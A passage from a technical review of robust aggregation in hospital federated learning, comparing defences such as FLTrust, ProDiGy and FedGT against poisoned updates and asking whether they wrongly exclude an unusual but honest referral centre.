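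Like larger batches, momentum does not reduce the differences between hospitals. In the *ProDiGy* tests, three of ten clients used the "a little is enough" attack against the median with mixing. Adding momentum raised accuracy from 57.8 to 80.6 per cent with i.i.d. data, but only from 11.7 to 15.9 per cent with strongly non-i.i.d. data.

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Data via Gradient Splitting* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) addressed another problem, that a long update gives an attacker many places to hide a change. The paper tested existing rules on photographs, with 20 per cent of clients malicious. When the data were non-i.i.d., rules that kept most of the updates let in more malicious ones. Rules that kept fewer updates shut the malicious ones out but also lost honest updates that the model needed.

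Their method tries to avoid both problems:

1. The server divides the parameters at random into groups, which splits every update into short pieces.
2. It applies a robust rule, such as Multi-Krum, to each group of pieces.
3. It measures how far each client's piece is from the result for that group, and adds up the client's distances over all the groups.
4. It averages the complete updates of the n − f clients with the lowest totals.

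The server uses the robust rule's results only as reference points, so the final average can include more of the honest clients' updates than the rule would. But the server still drops f clients in every round, even when all of them are honest. The five-hospital example has only one parameter, so there is nothing to split. With the median as the reference, E has the highest total, and the server returns −0.0125, as Multi-Krum did.

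### Comparing hospitals only with similar ones

If a server can sort clients into groups of similar ones, it can look for anomalies within each group. A referral centre would then be judged against other referral centres. Researchers have compared three ways to do this:

- **Declared attributes.** Clients state which minority group they belong to. An algorithm puts similar clients together in groups of at least k, and each group trains its own model. The server drops updates that are unusual for their group, then averages the groups' models, weighted by group size.
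- **Gaussian mixtures.** The server describes the updates as a combination of several bell-shaped clouds, which may have different centres and widths. It drops any update that would be very improbable under the whole combination.
- **Density clustering.** The server uses an algorithm called DBSCAN to find regions where many updates lie close together. It keeps the updates in or beside those regions and drops isolated ones.

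The tests used public records on incomes, Olympic athletes and bank customers. In each test, one client had flipped some of its labels. All three grouping methods rejected fewer honest updates from minority clients than a simpler rule that drops updates at an unusual distance from the average. Grouping by declared attributes gave the best results. Overall accuracy was about the same as with the simpler rule or slightly better. For declared attributes, a minimum group size of three clients gave better accuracy than a minimum of five.

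These results depend on the minority containing many similar clients. In two of the datasets, 19 of the 50 clients belonged to the minority, and in the third, 29 of 90 did. A minority that makes up about a third of the federation is easy to recognise as a group, but Hospital E has no similar hospitals to be grouped with.

In the five-hospital example, E would form a group of one, so the server would have no other update to compare with E's. If the server accepts groups of one, a malicious hospital can get its update accepted by being unusual. If groups must have at least two members, sorting the hospitals by disease rate puts E with D. The server then receives pushes of +0.02 and +0.30, with no third one to compare them with to find which is odd. Density clustering has a similar problem, because the smallest setting in the tests required five updates in a neighbourhood, and a federation of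 four hospitals can never have that many.

Declared attributes could help E only if someone checks them. Attackers can also collude to send similar updates. Two attacking hospitals that both push by +0.30 form the same group as two honest referral centres, so a method that accepts one pair must accept the other. FoolsGold would penalise both pairs.

Newer methods use groups in different ways, and each relies on an assumption that may not hold for hospitals. *SRFed* (2026) sorts the clients' models into clusters and uses cosine similarity to decide which cluster is malicious. Its guarantee requires most clients to be honest, but even then a small cluster can be honest too. If E ends up in a cluster by itself, the server still has to determine whether E is malicious or just has different data.

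*GShield* (2025) describes a server that uses clusters and Gaussian distributions to learn what honest updates look like during an initial trusted phase. This could suit hospitals, since staff know who the participants are and could check them before training starts. If E takes part in the trusted phase, the server learns to treat its updates as normal. But it also learns to accept updates from any participating hospital whose labels are already reversed, and it may flag a specialist centre that joins later as an attacker.

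*CARVY-FL* (2026) takes the opposite approach and makes each group as varied as possible. The server estimates each client's type from a short period of training, then puts many types in each group. Each group trains a separate model, and the models vote on every prediction. A malicious client can corrupt only its own group's model. The method is designed for clients with no classes in common, but it also needs several clients of each type. Suppose six hospitals form three groups of two, and only hospital E has seen a rare disease. Only the model from E's group can learn to recognise it, so the other two models will outvote it.

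### Two recent defences for non-i.i.d. data

*ProDiGy* proposes a rule that treats both isolation and excessive similarity as suspicious. The server gives each client two scores and multiplies them:

- The proximity score is high when a client's update is close to the others. It ignores the f − 1 nearest updates, so that colluding clients can't raise each other's scores, and the f furthest.
- The dissimilarity score looks at the client's update together with its f − 1 nearest neighbours. It divides their standard deviation by the length of their average, so a tight cluster of near-copies scores low.

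The server drops the f clients with the lowest combined scores and averages the rest, weighted by their scores.

As defined, the rule doesn't work with f = 1, because each client's neighbourhood then contains only the client itself, so the standard deviation and every combined score are zero. With five hospitals, f must therefore be 2. In the example, the server drops E and A and returns about −0.002. E's neighbours are varied enough to give it a good dissimilarity score, but its proximity score is so low that the server still drops it.

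The tests compared the new rule with plain averaging and with five older rules, each combined with mixing. They split the photographs using a Dirichlet distribution with α = 0.1 and the handwriting by writer. The table shows runs with momentum and ten local training steps per round.

| Clients (malicious) | Data | Attack | Plain average | Best older rule, with mixing | ProDiGy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
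| 10 (3) | Photographs | A little is enough | 23.6% | 25.5% | 57.2% |
| 10 (3) | Photographs | Reversed updates | 64.0% | 61.9% | 46.7% |
| 100 (30) | Handwriting | A little is enough | 4.0% | 22.4% | 87.5% |
| 100 (30) | Handwriting | Reversed updates | 87.3% | 82.9% | 79.2% |

The gains under the "a little is enough" attack are large, and they persist on data with a natural split. In both tests with reversed updates, however, plain averaging did best and ProDiGy did worse than the best older rule. *ProDiGy* attributes this to the wide spread of honest updates. In one round, an honest client's update was closer to a malicious client's update than to another honest client's. With no attacker, ProDiGy scored 66.2 per cent on the photographs and plain averaging scored 69.9 per cent, though these results have no margins of error.

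In SpectralKrum, by Tripathi and colleagues, the server keeps the last 50 combined updates and finds the main directions in which the model has been moving. It reduces each new update to its movement along those directions and uses Krum's scores to select several candidates. It then drops any candidate with too much movement in other directions and averages the remaining updates.

The tests used 100 clients, with ten taking part in each round, and photographs split with α = 0.1. The table shows accuracy averaged over all training rounds, which is lower than the final accuracy. Two clients were malicious in the attacked runs. In the steering attack, they made their updates look normal in the directions that SpectralKrum examines.

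| Rule | No attack | Steering attack | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric median | 57.8% | 39.6% | 57.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 55.2% | 45.2% | 55.8% |
| Multi-Krum | 51.7% | 51.0% | 50.4% |
| SpectralKrum | 44.5% | 49.7% | 39.0% |
| Krum | 26.8% | 26.4% | 27.3% |

SpectralKrum did much better than Krum and resisted the steering attack better than the geometric median. But Multi-Krum, which is much simpler, outperformed SpectralKrum in six of the seven settings, and the two were practically level in the other. With no attack, SpectralKrum scored 13 points below the geometric median. Tripathi and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no consistent advantage when harmful updates follow the usual directions, as they do when a client trains on flipped labels. A hospital with a label-mapping error would be one such case.

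Using the history could also prolong a hospital's exclusion. If the server has left E out of earlier rounds, the stored updates contain nothing learned from E's patients. E's next update will then move more in unfamiliar directions, which makes the server more likely to drop it again.

*Privacy Preserving and Robust Aggregation for Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Non-IID Settings* (Arazzi, Cihangiroglu and Nocera, 2025) describes a method designed for clients that specialise in different classes. The server tests each client's model on every class to find the one that the model recognises best. It then keeps the parameters that matter most for that class and shrinks the others before averaging. In tests with α between 0.125 and 0.5, accuracy was 5 to 20 per cent higher than with plain averaging and similar methods, none of which is a defence against malicious clients. The method could preserve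 what E's model has learned about a rare disease without needing a second hospital like E. However, the server must hold labelled examples of that disease, so it no longer relies on the updates alone.

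## Judging an update by evidence other than its peers

The limits on telling an unusual hospital from a malicious one apply only when the server has no evidence besides the updates. A server can also hold some patient records of its own or keep a history of each hospital, and staff can visit a hospital to inspect its data. The server can then judge updates by a standard other than the majority, though that standard can also be wrong.

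### A small set of trusted records

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, gave the server a small set of training examples that it knows to be correct. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It trains the current model on the trusted records, just as a hospital would, and gets a reference update Δ₀.
2. It computes the cosine similarity between each hospital's update and Δ₀, and replaces any negative value with 0. The result is the hospital's trust score, sᵢ.
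3. It rescales every hospital's update to the length of Δ₀.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores:

combined update = Σ sᵢ × (‖Δ₀‖ / ‖Δᵢ‖) × Δᵢ / Σ sᵢ

In the five-hospital example, the model predicts 10 per cent and the pushes are −0.05, −0.02, 0, +0.02 and +0.30. With one parameter, the similarity is 1 if a hospital pushes the same way as the server and −1 if it pushes the opposite way. Hospital C's push is zero, so it has no direction and no effect.

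| Sick patients in the trusted set | Server's push | Kept | Rejected | Combined push | Prediction after many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | −0.02 | A, B | D, E | −0.02 | 8% |
| 15% | +0.05 | D, E | A, B | +0.05 | 15% |

The result depends on the trusted set. If the set came from hospital B, where 8 per cent of patients have the disease, the server would reject the referral centre and settle at B's own rate, which is further from the correct 15 per cent than the median's answer. A set that matches all five hospitals gives the right answer, but the server reaches it by rejecting the two hospitals with the least disease. It also scales E's +0.30 down and D's +0.02 up to the same +0.05, so the result no longer reflects how unusual E is.

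Even a set drawn fairly from all five hospitals can lead the server to a wrong decision if the set is small. With 100 patients and a true rate of 15 per cent, the rate in the set typically differs from the true rate by about 3.6 percentage points. About one in 18 such sets would have fewer than ten sick patients, and the server would then reject E.

With more parameters, trust scores can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose a model gives each of three lesion types a probability of one third, and the trusted set is 50 per cent type 1, 40 per cent type 2 and 10 per cent type 3. If the scores are calculated from the three intercepts alone, a hospital with only type 1 cases scores 0.69, one with only type 2 scores 0.28, and one with only type 3 scores 0. The server therefore ignores the type 3 hospital's update in that round, even though the trusted set includes that rare type.

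The advantage is strong protection against large or opposing updates. If E sent +1,000, the server would cut it to the length of the server's own update. Because the majority no longer sets the direction, the method can also work when half or more of the clients are malicious. Cao and colleagues tested it against attacks designed specifically to defeat it. With 40 to 60 per cent of clients malicious, depending on the dataset, it matched the accuracy of ordinary training without attackers.

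In a large model, the hospitals' data also add much more than in the example. On handwritten digits with uneven labels, a model trained on the 100 trusted images alone got 21 per cent of test images wrong, compared with 5 per cent for FLTrust. When Cao and colleagues changed FLTrust to keep negative scores, the error rose to 28 per cent without any attack. When they skipped the rescaling, an attack that enlarged its updates raised the error to 94 per cent.

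One of their six datasets was medical, with 5,000 tissue images, in eight classes, from patients with colorectal cancer. They divided the training images among 40 simulated clients, eight of them malicious, and gave the server 100 trusted images. Then they made the trusted set less representative by taking more of it from one class. The table shows the percentage of test images that FLTrust misclassified.

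| Share of trusted set from one class | No attack | Flipped labels | Attack designed against FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% (balanced) | 10% | 12% | 13% |
| 40% | 11% | 12% | 14% |
| 60% | 13% | 17% | 89% |
| 80% | 13% | 21% | 89% |
| 100% | 89% | 89% | 89% |

FLTrust tolerated a moderate class imbalance in its trusted set well. When 60 or 80 per cent of the set came from one class, the model performed almost normally without an attack, but the tailored attack made it no better than guessing. A federation that tested its trusted set only without an attacker would miss this weakness. The experiment changed only the mix of classes, so it doesn't show what happens when the trusted images come from a different scanner or follow a different labelling practice.

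FLTrust has a proved guarantee for any number of malicious clients, but the proof assumes that the trusted set and every client's data come from the same distribution. The guaranteed error shrinks only as the trusted set grows, roughly as √(d / m₀) for d parameters and m₀ trusted records, however many patients the hospitals have. The guarantee is therefore too loose to be of much use for a network with a million parameters and 100 trusted images. *FoggyTrust* (2026) also argues that when clients' data differ, a small trusted set may not represent all of them, so the server may distrust honest updates.

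Cao and colleagues suggest that a company can ask its employees to create and label the trusted examples. A hospital federation would need real patients' records, permission to hold them centrally, and doctors to label them. If each hospital contributes some records instead, a bad hospital can corrupt the trusted set. Suppose the five hospitals contribute equally and hospital D reverses its labels. The trusted set would then show a disease rate of 30.2 per cent, and FLTrust would settle on that rate, as plain averaging does under the same fault.

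Later implementations also needed a rule for rounds in which no client's update agrees with the server's. In *Federated Art Chase* (2026), the server applies its own reference update in such a round, so it trains the shared model only on the trusted set.

### FLTrust with clients that join every round

*FedGraM* reports 2025 tests of FLTrust in which all 50 clients took part in every round, as hospitals usually can. The table shows the highest accuracy reached on everyday photographs with uneven labels (α = 0.2). The min-max and min-sum attacks use different limits to keep a harmful update close to the honest ones.

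| Attack | Plain average | Trimmed mean | FLTrust | FedGraM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little is enough | 71.1% | 50.1% | 72.4% | 71.6% |
| Designed against the trimmed mean | 33.0% | 60.1% | 67.4% | 67.9% |
| Min-max | 56.7% | 61.6% | 70.3% | 69.5% |
| Min-sum | 13.8% | 61.7% | 14.8% | 75.4% |

FLTrust held up against three attacks and failed completely against the fourth. It also failed on photographs of house numbers under the "a little is enough" attack, reaching only 19.6 per cent accuracy while plain averaging reached 93.7. With 500 clients, a tenth of them taking part in each round, FLTrust reached only 18 to 27 per cent on the everyday photographs under the same four attacks, though those tests used a smaller network. *FedGraM* attributes the difference to clients joining only occasionally, which puts their training out of step with the server's.

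These clients are simulated. The results include no score for FLTrust without an attacker, so they don't show how often it discounted honest clients.

FedGraM needs only one trusted example per class. The server feeds these examples through each client's model and compares the model's internal representations of them. A model that represents different classes in similar ways probably can't tell them apart, so the server drops the 30 per cent of models that separate the classes least. It drops that many even when every client is honest, and could easily drop the model of a hospital that has never seen some of the diseases. The method also became unreliable against the min-sum attack when the trusted examples covered only some of the classes.

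### Testing each hospital's model

A server with trusted records can also test each hospital's retrained model on them and score its predictions. The choice of score matters a great deal for a specialist hospital. Suppose the server has 100 test records, two of them from patients with a rare disease. E's model recognises both and gets 5 per cent of the other patients wrong. A's model misses both and gets 1 per cent of the others wrong.

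| Model | Overall accuracy | Average of the accuracies for the two groups |
|---|---|---|
| A | 97.0% | 49.5% |
| E | 95.1% | 97.5% |

A server that goes by overall accuracy would prefer A's model, while one that gives each group equal weight would strongly prefer E's.

*FedVal* (Valadi, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) builds a defence on this idea. The server scores every client's model on validation data and uses the scores to weight the models in the average. This score is more elaborate than the one in the table, but it also adds up results label by label, and the validation set is balanced between labels. In tests on photographs, handwriting and income records, the method raised accuracy on under-represented labels from 32 to 53 per cent. It also withstood attacks by 80 per cent of participating clients.

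This is one of the few defences that could increase an unusual hospital's influence for a good reason. But the server needs a list, in advance, of the diseases or groups of patients to score separately, and enough examples of each. If only two patients in the test set have the rare disease, the accuracy for that disease can only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent. If the test set has no such patients, E gets no credit for recognising them.

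*Federated Behavioural Planes* (2024) addresses hospitals whose patients are missing from the server's validation set. Besides measuring errors, the server looks at counterfactuals, which are changes to an input that would change the model's prediction. An honest client may do badly on that validation set, but its counterfactuals should still be plausible and similar to other clients'. Checking for this similarity partly brings back the comparison with peers, so a hospital with a real difference in equipment or labelling could still stand out.

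*FedVG* (2026) points out that validation loss can overlook differences in a network's deeper layers because it depends heavily on the last layer, which tends to absorb most of a client's local bias. FedVG's server therefore scores clients using gradients computed on the validation data.

### Comparing a hospital with its own past

A server that keeps each hospital's earlier updates can predict the next one and look for a sudden change. FLDetector, described earlier, works this way.

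In the five-hospital example, suppose the model's prediction rises from 10 to 15 per cent. Every hospital's push should then fall by 0.05, so E's should go from +0.30 to +0.25. If it does, the server can accept E's push however far it is from the others. If a software fault now makes D record every patient as healthy, D sends −0.15 instead of the expected −0.03, and the server can detect the fault from the difference of 0.12.

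If D had the same fault before training began, it would send −0.10 in the first round and −0.15 in the next. This fall of 0.05 is exactly the expected one, so the server would never detect the fault. This is a serious gap for hospitals. Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues (2025), in *FedGT*, consider corrupting the data before training the most realistic attack among established institutions, because an outsider is unlikely to control such a client during training. Reversed labels and miscalibrated scanners are also usually present before training starts.

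Honest changes in a hospital's data can look just like faults. If E starts to receive patients from another clinic and its disease rate rises from 40 to 52 per cent, its push is also 0.12 away from the prediction. A new scanner that doubles every brightness value can suddenly double some of the pushes. E's disease rate also varies by chance. With batches of 32 patients, it typically differs by about 12 percentage points from one batch to the next, so the server has to average over several rounds before it can detect a change of this size.

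The method is more useful within a single training run, when each hospital normally trains on a fixed set of records. The patients and scanners behind those records don't change during the run, so a lasting jump in a hospital's updates suggests a software failure or an intruder. When the federation retrains the model a year later with new patients, the same jump is much weaker evidence of either.

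### When the server can't see individual updates

All these methods need individual updates, which secure aggregation hides from the server. Some federations use secure aggregation anyway, because an update can reveal information about the records used to compute it. In one common approach, pairs of hospitals share secret random numbers that cancel out when the server adds the updates. If A and B agree on 7.30, A adds it to its push of −0.05 and B subtracts it from its push of −0.02. The server receives 7.25 and −7.32, which look meaningless separately but add up to the correct total of −0.07.

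The server can then calculate a plain average, but it can't give a hospital a trust score, test its model or store its history. Some robust rules have cryptographic versions. One reveals the distances between updates so the server can run Multi-Krum, but Xhemrishi and colleagues note that it isn't clear whether the distances leak further information. These rules still compare hospitals with one another.

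FedGT borrows a compromise from medical testing, where a laboratory can mix several people's samples and test the mixture. The server places hospitals in overlapping groups, sees only each group's combined model, and works out which hospitals would best explain the test results. In the main tests, it put 15 clients into eight groups of four, and it could not combine the group totals to find the total for fewer than four clients. The server ran the group tests in only one round, which needed about twice as much communication as a round of ordinary secure aggregation.

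To test the groups, the server measures how well each group's combined model performs on a small validation set and where its last layer falls along the main direction in which the models' last layers differ. It clusters the groups by these two numbers, then treats those in the best-performing cluster as free of malicious clients and every other group as containing at least one.

A much smaller version shows how differences between honest hospitals can mislead it. Suppose one group contains A, B and D, another contains B, C and E, and the group whose model does worse on the server's validation records is flagged. The groups' average pushes are about −0.017 and +0.093 respectively. If 8 per cent of the validation patients are sick, the group with E does worse. The suspects are then C and E, because B also belongs to the group that passed. If 15 per cent are sick, the other group does worse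 and the suspects are A and D. Every hospital is honest in both cases. C is the most typical of the five, but it is suspected in the first case because it shares a group with E.

Xhemrishi and colleagues tested FedGT on digits, photographs and the skin lesion data from FLamby. They divided the digits and photographs evenly. For the skin lesion data, they made 15 clients from the six centres by repeatedly splitting the largest client in half, and the server held 100 validation images. In one set of attacks, malicious clients relabelled one class as another, such as melanomas as harmless moles.

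They tried two ways to choose which clients to exclude. In the count version, the server estimates the number of malicious clients and removes that many. In the threshold version, it removes every client for which the evidence that it is malicious exceeds a threshold. Their published error scores imply the following results, averaged over tests with different numbers of attackers.

| Data | Wrong group tests | Clients misjudged out of 15, count version | Clients misjudged out of 15, threshold version |
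|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 5.4% | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Photographs | 9.2% | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| Skin lesions | 19.5% | 2.6 | 5.9 |

The misjudged clients include attackers that the server missed and honest clients that it removed. In the experiment on photographs, with five clients acting as attackers, the attack made the model misclassify nearly 40 per cent of the images it targeted when there was no defence, 25 per cent with the geometric median, and 18 and 5 per cent with the two versions of FedGT.

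On skin lesions, both versions of FedGT limited this attack better than an ideal defence that removed exactly the malicious clients, because FedGT also removed some honest clients whose very unusual data had been biasing the model towards certain labels. Xhemrishi and colleagues count this as a benefit because the model's overall performance improved. But they don't report accuracy for the removed clients' own patients, so removing those clients could have done the same harm as excluding a referral centre without the results showing it. In another attack, the threshold version sometimes made the opposite mistake and removed the more typical clients, leaving the model to train on the unusual ones.

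The FedGT paper concludes that its test assumes honest clients behave similarly, and that a new test is needed when clients' data really differ. FedGT therefore reduces the conflict between privacy and security but doesn't solve the problem of hospitals with unusual data.

### What known institutions can check

Hospitals in a federation know who the other members are, so they can use checks that would be impossible among millions of phones.

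| Check | Main cost | How a dishonest hospital could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the data at enrolment | Small counts may identify patients, and sharing them may need approval | Report figures that match its invented records |
| Testing the shared model at each hospital | Staff time and labelled test patients at every site | Report false scores |
| Contract with penalties | Negotiation between several legal teams | Break the contract without being caught |
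| Audit on site | Expert time, travel and access to patient records | Show the auditor different records from those used in training |

A summary might give the disease rate, patients' ages, scanner models and labelling rules. It is most useful for catching honest mistakes, provided that staff prepare it separately from the training data. If D's clinic reports a rate of 12 per cent and the model predicts 10 per cent, the push should be +0.02. A push of −0.10 shows that something went wrong between the clinic and the training software. If D calculated the summary from the faulty training records, the summary would give a rate of 0 per cent, which matches the push of −0.10. The federation could also use the summaries to compare similar hospitals, although grouping by declared attributes is difficult in a small federation.

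Local testing shows which hospitals benefit from the model, but they shouldn't simply vote on the results. In the example, leaving out E, the referral centre, brings the prediction closer to the disease rates at A, B and C, so an honest vote would exclude E by three to two. It would be better to treat a bad result at one hospital as a reason to investigate, even if the other four are satisfied.

An auditor can make it harder for a hospital to switch records by rerunning a round of training on the audited data and checking that it produces the update the hospital sent. This works only if the hospital has saved the starting model, the software version and the order of its training batches. The auditor can do this inside the hospital, so the records don't have to leave.

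### What practitioners rely on

Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 people with experience of cross-silo federated learning projects between May and September 2025. Nine worked mainly in healthcare. All 21 said their projects operated under legal contracts, which covered terms including the training procedure, what data each member must supply, who may use the model, and penalties for violations. Every deployment had one trusted coordinator, who handled the paperwork and the aggregation.

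A contract gives members enough confidence to start and a way to respond after an attack, but Kuo and colleagues point out that it doesn't itself stop one. It also can't prevent a label-mapping error that nobody knows about. One healthcare platform said it didn't use privacy-enhancing technologies at the time because its collaborations didn't require them. In such a federation, the server could examine individual updates, and the conflict with secure aggregation wouldn't arise. An interviewee from finance, however, expected that members would eventually be unwilling to trust a single party.

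Interviewees worried less than researchers do about differences between patients, and very few were explicitly concerned that these would make the model worse. They more often mentioned unequal amounts of data, because a member with few records may gain the most from the model while contributing the least. Federations therefore tend to form among organisations of similar size, and some require roughly equal contributions. A small specialist centre like E could be excluded before any defence was applied to its updates.

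The study doesn't measure how often attacks or faults occur, and only four of the 21 came from organisations that supplied data. But it does suggest that researchers studying malicious clients make different assumptions about these projects than the people running them do. The projects' current safeguards are mostly about choosing members and holding them responsible.

### Investigating before excluding

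Most flags will be false if serious faults are rare. Suppose 1 per cent of hospitals have a serious fault, and the server flags 90 per cent of the faulty hospitals but also 10 per cent of the sound ones. Among 1,000 hospitals, it would flag 9 faulty ones and 99 sound ones, so only one flag in 12 would be correct. Automatic exclusion would mostly remove sound hospitals. A phone call and a look at some images might settle many cases instead.

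Two federations described earlier show what an investigation can find. In the mammogram project in Greece and Serbia, the hospitals' doctors helped the team find both errors and ordinary differences between patients. In the breast density federation, one institution's odd mix of labels came from its clinical protocol. A server with only the updates couldn't have distinguished errors from legitimate differences in either case. The response depends on the cause. Staff can correct a wrong scan, software can adjust pixel intensity, and doctors have to agree on a labelling rule.

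Investigators need access to hospitals' systems, which hospitals don't always give. Kuo and colleagues' interviewees said that developers usually have limited access to another organisation's systems, which makes faults hard to trace. One reported that some hospitals' IT departments refused administrator access, so researchers would probably have to visit in person. Abtahi and colleagues add that privacy law can restrict audits across institutions. They estimate, from projection rather than measurement, that a poisoned federated model could go undetected for more than a year, partly because responsibility is spread over so many sites.

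One proposal is for data stewards to watch which hospitals' models disagree most with the rest, and another is for radiologists to review cases where a new version of a model disagrees with the previous two. Nobody has yet validated these proposals or worked out what they would cost. Both start from disagreement, as the automatic defences do, but a person examines the cases before anyone decides whether the hospital is at fault.
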